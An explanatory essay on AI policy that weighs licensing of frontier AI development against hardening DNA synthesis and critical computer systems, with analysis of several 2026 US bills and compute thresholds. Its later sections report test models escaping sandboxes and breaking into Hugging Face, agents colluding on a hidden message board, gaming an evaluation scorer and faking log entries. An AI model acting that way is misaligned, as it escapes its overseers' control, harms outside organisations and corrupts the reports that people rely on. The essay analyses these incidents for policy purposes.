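# Licensing AI development or restricting access to dangerous physical and computer systems: which policy reaches the threat

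## The two policies and the chain of events each tries to break

Governments can try to prevent a catastrophe involving artificial intelligence (AI) with two broad kinds of policy. The first controls AI itself, using licences, temporary halts or bans to determine who may build the most capable systems and on what conditions. The second, called hardening, controls what a catastrophe would need besides AI, such as dangerous pathogens, made-to-order DNA and access to the computers that run power grids and water supplies. Hardening includes any measure outside the AI model that makes an attack harder to carry out, less damaging or easier to recover from.

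Members of the US Congress proposed both policies in 2026. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban "superintelligence" and halt other advanced AI work until a new federal department had written safety rules. Firms would then have to file plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes this as a permit process. Senator Tom Cotton had proposed restricting access in January, with a bill to make companies that manufacture DNA check their orders and customers, which Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* summarises. In June many scientists, former security officials and company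 heads signed an open letter asking Congress to make such checks mandatory, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped to organise it.

The two camps overlap. The chief executives of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed the DNA letter, as did the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*. The signatories agreed that support for the checks "does not depend on any particular view of AI", whereas support for requiring a permit to train AI models does. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found that the shape of their AI legislation was still unclear.

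### Training, weights and access

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large mathematical function whose output for a given input depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in text that includes nearly the whole internet, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) outline this process in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. In post-training, which follows, the developer shows the model examples of good answers and rewards it for outputs that human raters or automatic checks approve. The model usually also learns to refuse dangerous requests at this stage.

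Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a rough measure of scale. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system, meaning one near the highest capability of its day, at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and count only five to ten firms in the United States that build them. Those figures are much of the reason people consider controlling AI development at the training stage. But some of what a system can do appears only after training. The same model performs better on many tasks when its operator lets it compute for longer before it answers, and better again when engineers connect it to other software.

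A trained model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the company's servers. Users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API, a channel by which one program calls another) and receive only the answers. The company can filter requests and answers, close the accounts of customers who break its rules, or withdraw the model. Under open-weight release, the company publishes the file. Outsiders can then study the model, build on it and depend less on a few large firms, but nobody can recall the copies.

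Safeguards are much weaker once outsiders have a model's weights. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which people with that access cheaply removed a model's safeguards. Weights can also get out without the company choosing to publish them. Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after Meta made it available to researchers on request. Hosted access is safer, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse.

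### The misuse chain

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of AI. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to such harm into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. For a catastrophic attack, it helps to divide the path into six steps instead, because getting hold of a model and getting hold of a virus are very different obstacles.

| Link | What happens | Measures that act there |
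|---|---|---|
| 1. Training | A developer trains a model with a dangerous capability | Moratorium; licence to train |
| 2. Release or theft | The developer opens a hosted service or publishes the weights, or a thief takes them | Licence to release; security rules attached to a licence |
| 3. Access | The attacker gets the use of the model | Customer checks and account bans, on hosted services only |
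| 4. Planning | The model helps the attacker to choose a method and solve problems | Safeguards inside the model, such as trained refusals |
| 5. Materials or entry | The attacker obtains a pathogen or breaks into a network | Hardening: checks on DNA orders, repaired software, tighter access to control systems |
| 6. Damage and recovery | The attack does harm, and the victims try to contain it | Hardening: vaccines, backups, spare capacity, repair plans |

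A moratorium, a temporary halt on all covered development, acts only on the first link in the chain. It stops new models but leaves all existing ones in place, including the open-weight models already on private machines. A licence can also affect later links, because the authority granting it can set conditions, such as how a company must guard its weights. Bernardi and colleagues call measures on development and diffusion "capability-modifying" and measures on later links "adaptation". They borrow the contrast from climate policy, where governments can cut emissions or build sea walls.

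An attacker has to get through every link, so the chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances of getting through each link, given success at the earlier ones. If we suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance is 50% at each of six links, the attack succeeds about 1.6% of the time. Lowering the chance at any one link to 5% cuts the total tenfold, to about 0.16%. On this simple picture, a government should work on the link where a reduction costs least.

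The picture is too simple in at least two ways. First, links can fail together. If the weights leak at the second link, the account bans at the third are useless and the attacker can remove the refusals at the fourth, so a single leak defeats all three barriers. Second, the early links are common to all attackers, whereas each attacker has to get past the middle ones separately. If nobody trains a model, no attacker can use it for any kind of attack. If a model is trained and its weights become public, anyone with the hardware can use it, and the only remaining safeguard is whatever protection exists at links five and six.

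Hardening, by contrast, blocks one route of attack regardless of who or what planned it. A DNA company that refuses a dangerous order stops the customer whether the plan came from a licensed American model, a stolen one, a foreign one or a textbook. But the refusal does not protect the power grid. Defenders have to foresee the routes an attack might take and secure them one at a time, and an attacker who finds one route shut may try the next.

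The two policies also burden ordinary users differently. In an example from Bernardi and colleagues, a developer removes a model's knowledge of virology or blocks questions about it. That may hinder a bioterrorist, but it may also hinder students and scientists trying to combat disease. A measure at the fifth link can guard the materials without restricting the knowledge.

One of their cases, a theft of military secrets, illustrates the chain. A company trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. A criminal opens an account and uses the model to write spear-phishing messages, which are emails tailored to particular employees to trick them into giving access. An employee of an arms manufacturer falls for one, and the criminal gets into the firm's systems. He sells what he finds to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people die as a result.

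The manufacturer could have broken this chain in several places without knowing anything about the model. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that firms make staff names and contact details harder to find (they call this avoidance), train employees to spot false emails and let very few of them open sensitive files (defence), and plant misleading documents among the real ones so that a theft does less damage (remedy). Punishment also counts as avoidance, since it works mainly by deterring the crime. A licensing authority would have had a harder time, because the dangerous capability was skill at writing a convincing email, which is close to what the AI company's honest customers pay for.

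An attack with a pathogen would follow the same sequence, except that the fifth link is physical. The attacker needs the pathogen, or the DNA to construct it, along with equipment and practical skill, none of which the model can provide through chat. The case for hardening is strongest where the attacker depends on something that few suppliers sell.

### The loss-of-control chain

Loss of control means harm from an AI system that acts against the intentions of those who run it. The chain loses two of its six links, both near the front, because nobody has to release the model and no attacker has to get access to it. Bernardi and colleagues note that in some of these cases the system need not have a "user".

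The chain of events begins in training, when a model acquires a tendency that its developer did not intend and may not notice. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties, if they arise, will probably do so at this stage, when developers also find it hardest to tell what a model can do and is inclined to do. They mention early experiments in which models seemed to deceive their developers to keep their initial goals, and add that researchers dispute whether such results predict behaviour outside the laboratory. The developer next runs the model on its own computers, to test it or put it to work. The model exceeds the limits on that work, gains access to other systems or resources, and does damage. People then either regain control of it or fail to.

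Part of this chain of events occurred at several companies in 2026. OpenAI disclosed in late July that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* recounts this case, in which OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had also accessed four other public services. It also describes three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got from test environments into the real systems of outside organisations. Meta reported that one of its models had hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access.

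In the OpenAI case, the chain ran from training to testing to entry, without a public release. The damage was far from catastrophic, and a badly configured test, as at Meta, is a more ordinary failing than an AI system pursuing its own plans. Still, the incidents show that an AI system can break into a stranger's computers before any customer has used it, which used to be speculative.

The timing of a rule therefore matters more here than it does for misuse. If an authority examines a model only before public deployment, this chain has already started. A rule on training, or inspection during development, comes early enough. Refusals do not help much, because they are meant to block people's harmful requests, and here no person made one. Hardening still helps somewhat. Better defences at Hugging Face might have kept the models out, as they might have kept out a human intruder, and a DNA company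 can reject a suspicious order whether a person or an AI placed it.

That protection works only if the system has to break in or buy something. Bernardi and colleagues also consider a gradual loss of control, in which people increasingly rely on AI to make decisions. In that case, the system doesn't need to do either, because its owners have already given it access.

### What decides between the policies

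The choice between the policies depends largely on which chain one fears more. Someone who worries mainly about terrorists with a capable assistant can ask why the government does not guard the fifth link first. Someone who worries mainly about the AI itself will see that link as a late and unreliable place to stop it. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", and in an interview carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Sanders spoke of an intelligence that "could act independently of human control". The bill also addresses misuse, by banning systems that help people design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The signatories of the DNA letter addressed only misuse, and even there called the evidence on present-day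 biological threats "genuinely mixed".

Even if the threat is the AI itself, a restriction on models may not last, because training to a given level of performance gets cheaper as hardware and methods improve. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3. A government can supervise ten firms, but if thousands of small groups could build the same capability, it would have to supervise them all, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable.

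A restriction that lasts only a few years may still be worth having if defenders use the time, so the speed of hardening matters as much as its strength. Progress on DNA screening has been slow. Synthesis companies set up a consortium for voluntary safeguards in 2009, and in June 2026 the signatories of the letter were still asking Congress for a law. The executive branch has since designed a screening policy, but it covers only federally funded science, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation. The leading AI companies and several DNA manufacturers support screening. If less popular defences take as long, a restriction on models would have to last well over a decade to give defenders enough time.

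## What a licence for AI development would require

How long a restriction on AI models could last depends partly on what the law would forbid, and people use "licensing" for rules that forbid different things. Strictly, a licensing rule for AI development forbids developers from training or releasing a covered model until an authority gives permission. Such a rule has five parts: the thing licensed (a training run, a model, a company or a release), what brings a developer under the rule, the authority that decides, the standard applicants must meet, and the penalty for proceeding without permission.

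A licensing law would have to specify the activity that needs a licence, the threshold that triggers the requirement, the authority that grants the licence, the standard an applicant must meet, and the penalty for proceeding without a licence. A hypothetical provision could read: "No company may begin a training run of 10^25 operations or more until the Department of Commerce finds that its security plan meets published rules, and a company that begins without permission shall pay $1 million a day."

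Small changes to the sentence would produce a different policy. If it required a licence to release a model rather than to train one, a company could build any model and use it on its own computers without permission, so the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during testing would not have needed a licence. If it licensed the company, as governments charter banks, the authority would judge the firm's management and security, and might not decide on each new model separately. If Congress left the authority to write the standard later, nobody could say in advance whether the licence would be a formality or close to a ban.

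### Licences and the rules that resemble them

A developer that needs a licence must wait until the authority grants it, whereas a developer subject only to a stop order, which is a power to halt a particular model, can carry on unless the authority acts. American drug law has used both approaches. After 1938 a manufacturer filed an application and could sell its drug 60 days later unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, manufacturers have had to wait for approval.

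When nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, a licensing requirement keeps it off the market at the developer's expense, while a system that relies on stop orders allows it to be sold and exposes the public to any risk.

Several milder rules are also called licensing, and the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) contains most of them. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, in July. The wording of its registration rule closely resembles a licence, since a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement gives only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and the rule sets no safety standard for accepting it. A company that fails to file pays $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year. That is a small fine for the companies covered,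 which must have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

The bill would also require developers to publish a report by the time they release each new frontier model, including the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year with no financial interest in the company. The auditor would check whether the company has followed its own published safety framework, which is easier than judging whether the framework is good enough.

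The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced in March, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes a law that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*. Under the bill, companies could still train any model that their existing data centres can handle.

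| Rule | What the developer has to do | If the authority does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | File its identity and contacts | Work goes ahead | Yearly statement in the FRONTIER Act |
| Disclosure | Publish information about a model | Work goes ahead | Report with each new model, same bill |
| Audit | Let an outsider inspect it | Work goes ahead | Yearly compliance audit, same bill |
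| Stop order | Halt when told to | Work goes ahead | Emergency order, same bill |
| Licence | Get permission first | Work waits | Company charter in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| Moratorium | Halt until a date or condition | Work waits | Data-centre bill of March 2026 |
| Ban | Never do it | Work stays illegal | Superintelligence clause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |

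### How the idea reached Congress

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM said she wanted rules on particular uses of AI instead and saw no need for a new agency.

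Two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues developed the idea more fully in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They described three difficulties with the most capable models: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to keep a released model from doing harm, and models spread quickly once they exist. They proposed that governments set safety standards, monitor developers through registration and reporting, and find a way to enforce the standards. A licence was one possible means of enforcement, to be weighed against weaker ones such as voluntary certification. They thought it more clearly suited to deployment than to training.

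Legislators then had to settle which models to cover. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would have required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes to its definition of covered models at least every two years, based on what models could contribute to chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber attacks. In June 2026 Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Trahan's office, shows that the draft already used much of the FRONTIER Act's vocabulary, including "independent verification organization", an outside body that inspects a developer. In that line of bills, the government would license these inspectors rather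 than the developers.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill includes a true licensing requirement, along with a moratorium and a ban. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day.

The rules would apply to AI systems based on the amount of compute used to train them. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the sponsors of the proposed ban define an advanced AI system as one whose training took 10^25 operations or more. A new secretary of AI would adjust that threshold every year, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

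The moratorium would come first and take effect immediately. While it lasted, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples), or deploy one that had not already been released. Companies could apparently keep selling models they had already released. But the rule, as The Standard describes it, would seem to stop them from retraining those models to fix dangerous flaws.

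The pause has no fixed end date and lasts until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set the safety rules. A president or Congress that disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or withholding funding, so opponents of the law could end up making it stricter.

After the pause, the bill would license companies as well as the development and deployment of their models. Stan reports that any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. This would be in addition to the development plan and the deployment approval, so a company with a charter could still be unable to release a particular model. The department could also order a company to modify a model already in use, disconnect it from the internet or make it inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

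The standard is the least finished part because the department would write it, but the bill gives some indication of what the rules would forbid. According to Roll Call, its "superintelligence precursor characteristics" include deceiving humans, modifying one's own functions and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. When he introduced the bill, Casar added the capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. The effect would depend heavily on how strictly officials read such a list. Nearly any capable language model can write a deceptive sentence on request, so few models would pass if officials counted that as a capacity to deceive.

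People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A rich company can budget for a fine, but not for a prison term for the executive who approved the training run. Other individuals could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could forfeit intellectual property and assets connected with a violation, or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced and permanent dissolution.

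The permanent ban on superintelligence would outlast the moratorium, and no charter would lift it. At the start of September, the sponsors' summary of the ban covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, which arguably described systems already on sale. By 23 September, their announcement, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, referred to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". That sets a higher bar, but someone would still have to decide which domains to count and which humans to compare. A second clause covers systems able to destroy or disempower humanity, and nobody can test for that capability by letting a system try.

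### What 10^25 operations means

Engineers estimate the compute for a training run with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are, roughly, the model's weights. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more.

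Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the 10^25 threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, so the moratorium would cover the model, but below the 10^26 threshold in the FRONTIER Act, which would not treat it as a frontier model. Meta reported a similar total, 3.8 × 10^25 operations, for Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights it published in July 2024. Doubling both the example model's parameters and its training tokens would quadruple the total to 1.44 × 10^26, above both thresholds.

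A company with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290 days. An authority would have a reasonable chance of noticing either project because of the number of chips, but it would have only about a month to notice the smaller one before it finished.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the parameters used for each token. A model with a trillion parameters in total but 50 billion active at a time, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, comes to 4.5 × 10^24 operations and falls below the threshold in both bills. The formula also leaves out post-training, which can be a large share of the total compute. The FRONTIER Act adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) to the original run, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by moving work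 from one stage to the other.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce official in charge raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This fits poorly with the bill's instruction to take account of improvements in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a threshold meant to track danger would sometimes need to fall. Yearly adjustment, as in the Sanders–Casar bill, is more flexible, but it gives one official a great deal of power over who needs a licence.

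### Compulsory tests, inspections and stop orders

Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 that comes close to a licence. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), S. 2938, would have the Department of Energy set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed a covered system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, and publishing a system as open source counts as deploying it. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket, a website that tracks bills, and changing that definition would require a rule from the Energy Secretary and the approval of Congress.

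Hawley's bill sets no standard that a model must meet. The department's testers would attack the model as skilled criminals might and write a formal report on the risks, but a developer that had cooperated could release its model immediately afterwards, even if the results were terrible. The purpose is to collect evidence for a later decision. Within 360 days the department would recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, possibly including licensing, and would also present options as drastic as "potential nationalization". The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

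The strongest power in the FRONTIER Act is the stop order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute materially to the incident by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore covers both misuse and loss of control.

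An order would take effect as soon as the department served it on the company. It would have to identify the dangerous conduct, give a basis for the decision and state what would end the order. The Secretary could limit it to one group of users or one channel of access. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also apply to any model made by altering the original's weights, so a company could not avoid it by slightly retraining and renaming the model. The Secretary could also stop the development or internal use of a model that had never been released to customers.

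But the Secretary would have to find out in time, which the bill tries to ensure by imposing several duties. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Large developers must summarise the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The biggest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also submit to an independent verification organisation.

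These organisations are the bill's licence holders. At least every six months, they would judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and they would refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a looser test than showing that the model is safe. An inspector would generally lose its licence if models it had approved fell short, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. That gives inspectors a reason to be strict. Even after a bad report, the Secretary would have to issue an order to keep a model off the market.

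A stop order also works only if the company can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require certain entities to maintain the technical means of shutting down certain technology, and would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Kill Switch Act including Artificial Intelligence authority governance was introduced* (2026). A draft bill from Anthropic uses similar thresholds, 50 casualties or $1 billion, but would require the government to get a court order to stop a dangerous model. A judge would be a check on an official who wanted to punish a disfavoured company, though the hearing would delay the response in an emergency.

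The EU AI Act, which is already in force, shows that rules with similar thresholds can impose different requirements. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, almost exactly the Sanders–Casar trigger. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents, but can release the model without waiting for permission. The Commission can later demand changes, restrict the model or have it withdrawn, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the terms used for the American bills, the Act combines disclosure and supervision with a stop order.

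Of these measures, only the Sanders–Casar bill would license developers, and it had not left committee when Tom's Guide described it in November 2026. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Sanders says he will revive his then, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors in the House, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda from the first day.

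Democratic majorities would make committee hearings more likely, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, although in June his administration required an export licence for two Anthropic models.

### Models or companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that build frontier AI, identified by something like total spending on AI research and development. They think legislators have been wrong to target individual models above a compute threshold.

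One argument for licensing companies rather than individual models is that training compute has become a worse guide to a model's abilities. It was a fair guide when nearly all progress came from bigger training runs, but more of the gains now come after pretraining. Another argument is that some of the danger depends on how a company runs itself, including whether thieves can steal the weights, whether staff can report a problem, and how the company uses its unreleased models. A rule that applies to one model at a time would handle these matters awkwardly. A high spending threshold would also exempt universities and small firms, including those that build something useful on a large model.

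The opposite worry is a small company with a dangerous model. Spending measures the size of a business, so any threshold set with OpenAI in mind could miss a clever group that has a cheap method or starts from a model somebody else has published. Ball and Ramakrishnan can answer that frontier models have so far been too expensive for small groups to develop, but that may change because the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling.

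The FRONTIER Act combines the approaches. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and has to publish reports, disclose incidents and obey stop orders. Only "large" companies also have to register, commission an audit and publish a safety framework. A company counts as large only if it has both spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken more than $50 million in revenue over the same three years. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, spent all of it on training and sold nothing would therefore be exempt from these heavier duties, even though it might well be working directly towards superintelligence.

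A company licence suits questions whose answers change little from one model to the next, such as physical security. The decision to release a model depends on what that model can do, which an inspection of the company's management cannot establish. The Sanders–Casar bill accounts for this by requiring both a charter and an approval, but the trigger for both is still the compute threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan object to.

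### The comparison with drug approval

People who favour licensing often ask for an "FDA for AI", and the Sanders–Casar bill resembles American drug law. A drug company must send the FDA its plan before it tries a new drug on people, and the agency has 30 days to object. The company must then win approval, based on the results of its trials, before it can sell the drug. The bill would similarly require a plan before development and approval before deployment.

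Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison with drug regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They use the term "approval regulation" for a system that requires a minimum of experiments and makes the licence depend at least partly on the results. Its great advantage is that it forces companies to produce evidence. A manufacturer will pay for drug trials if it cannot sell the drug without them, but it has less reason to look hard for problems if it can. Hawley's bill would also compel companies to produce some of this evidence, but it would not require an approval decision based on the results.

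Carpenter and Ezell nonetheless argue that the FDA's method would suit frontier AI badly if governments copied it unchanged. Their first reason is that a drug is a particular molecule at a particular dose, so the pill on sale is the same as the pill in the trial. A developer can alter a model every few weeks, and customers connect it to tools and give it instructions that the testers never saw. An authority that required a new approval for every change would receive more applications than it could review, but if it required none, the model in use would soon differ from the one it had approved.

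AI testing also faces a different kind of uncertainty from drug trials, which work because researchers know roughly what to measure and can estimate how often it happens. Carpenter and Ezell describe some AI risks as cases of Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can give a sensible probability because nobody knows the range of possible outcomes. Ordinary statistics help only with part of this. If a model refuses all 3,000 dangerous requests a tester sends, the tester can be about 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than one in a thousand requests of the same kind. That estimate does not cover a determined attacker, who looks for a different kind of request that works and, once he finds one, can reuse it and tell others.

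A bad drug mostly injures the people who take it, and the FDA can weigh their risk against their own benefit. An AI model can harm people who never used it, for example by helping someone start an epidemic, and copies of a published model can pose the same danger anywhere. Responsibility for an AI system is also more divided than for a drug. One company may train the model, another adapt it, a third run it and a fourth build it into a product, so an authority that licenses only the developer will miss decisions the others make.

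A new drug harms no one while it is stored in a laboratory, so a government that controls human trials and sales controls most of the danger. But an AI system can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. To give the same protection, a licence would have to cover internal use as closely as the FDA covers trials on people.

Despite these difficulties, Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They suggest that governments learn from other kinds of AI regulation while researchers improve the tests, which may reduce some of the difficulties. Hawley's programme, which includes a year of testing before the first recommendation to Congress, follows similar reasoning. This approach makes sense if dangerous models arrive slowly enough for a government to learn from milder ones first, but supporters of an immediate pause do not believe they will.

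## The case for licensing or stopping AI development

People who want an immediate halt and people who would settle for a licence mostly start from the same argument. Few of them state it in full, but a reader can put it together from their writings as five premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause harms that nobody can compensate or reverse.
2. A model can behave dangerously during training or testing, before its developer releases it.
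3. Developers cannot reliably predict such behaviour or remove it.
4. Competition punishes a developer that waits until it can.
5. Frontier training still happens at a few large sites that a government can find.

If all five premises are true, a government should act before an AI system is released or causes harm. It should not leave the decision to the companies, and it has a practical way to make them obey. The premises alone do not settle how strict the control should be.

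### Harms that nobody can compensate

The law handles most dangerous products through liability. A firm that carelessly hurts someone has to pay, and the fear of paying makes firms careful. But a firm cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion could cause an accident costing $10 trillion, and a $20 million precaution would lower the chance of that accident by 1 in 100,000. The precaution is worth $100 million to society but saves the company only $10 million in expected losses, so a company that considers only its own finances will skip it. Payment also cannot bring back anyone the accident kills. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Zvi, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as wanting regulation in addition to the existing liability rules, and agrees with him.

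But delay also does irreversible harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even roughly right, some people who die during a pause would otherwise have lived.

Advocates of a pause usually reply, correctly, that it would postpone the benefits of AI, whereas extinction would eliminate them along with everything else. But whether a pause is worth the delay depends on how much danger it would remove, and nobody has a good estimate of that. Suppose a one-year pause delays cures that would have saved 10 million people. If it also lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it saves 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive, in expectation. If it lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, it saves 8 million,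 fewer than the 10 million lost to the delay, although counting future generations would change the result enormously.

The premise does not depend on extinction. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written for Breakthrough Journal by two longtime critics of environmental alarm, dismisses most extinction scenarios as far-fetched. But it grants that an AI-enabled nuclear war would be unthinkable even if humanity survived. The damage from such a war would far exceed what any company could pay for.

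### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence that a model can do harm before its release. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own, using software tools) can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data to prove it had succeeded. The models ran under reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI, and the main one was a research model that the company used only internally.

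OpenAI then let in outside investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work in isolation. By mistake, some had impossible tasks. Those agents began looking for ways to cheat and found traces of other agents at work in a piece of software they all used. On the evening of 8 July, one agent used that software to set up a message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 had taken part, and they had sent one another over 70,000 messages and files.

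The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They did not submit them because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how an agent had got its flag. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the simple cheat would have worked, but hundreds of agents spent days on ways to fool it. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments. Some agents with little budget left ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, to gather information for the group.

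The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might contain clues about the scorer. On 11 July, after one agent found a way in, about 700 joined the attack. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, and over 90% of them took part. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the runs ended for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access on 13 July.

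METR judged that the attack was "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and only secondarily, if at all, by a wish to steal answers. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, but many of these agents had already concluded that their tasks had no answer to steal and were trying to defeat the evaluation itself. "Motive" here describes the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked and implies nothing about feelings. In that reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned task and went ahead because it would help the other agents.

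About 7% of the agent records METR examined also contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes METR found were small tests aimed at the scorer, not at human readers. But the investigators could not rule out having missed better fakes. They had six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable", to read most of the material. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the text.

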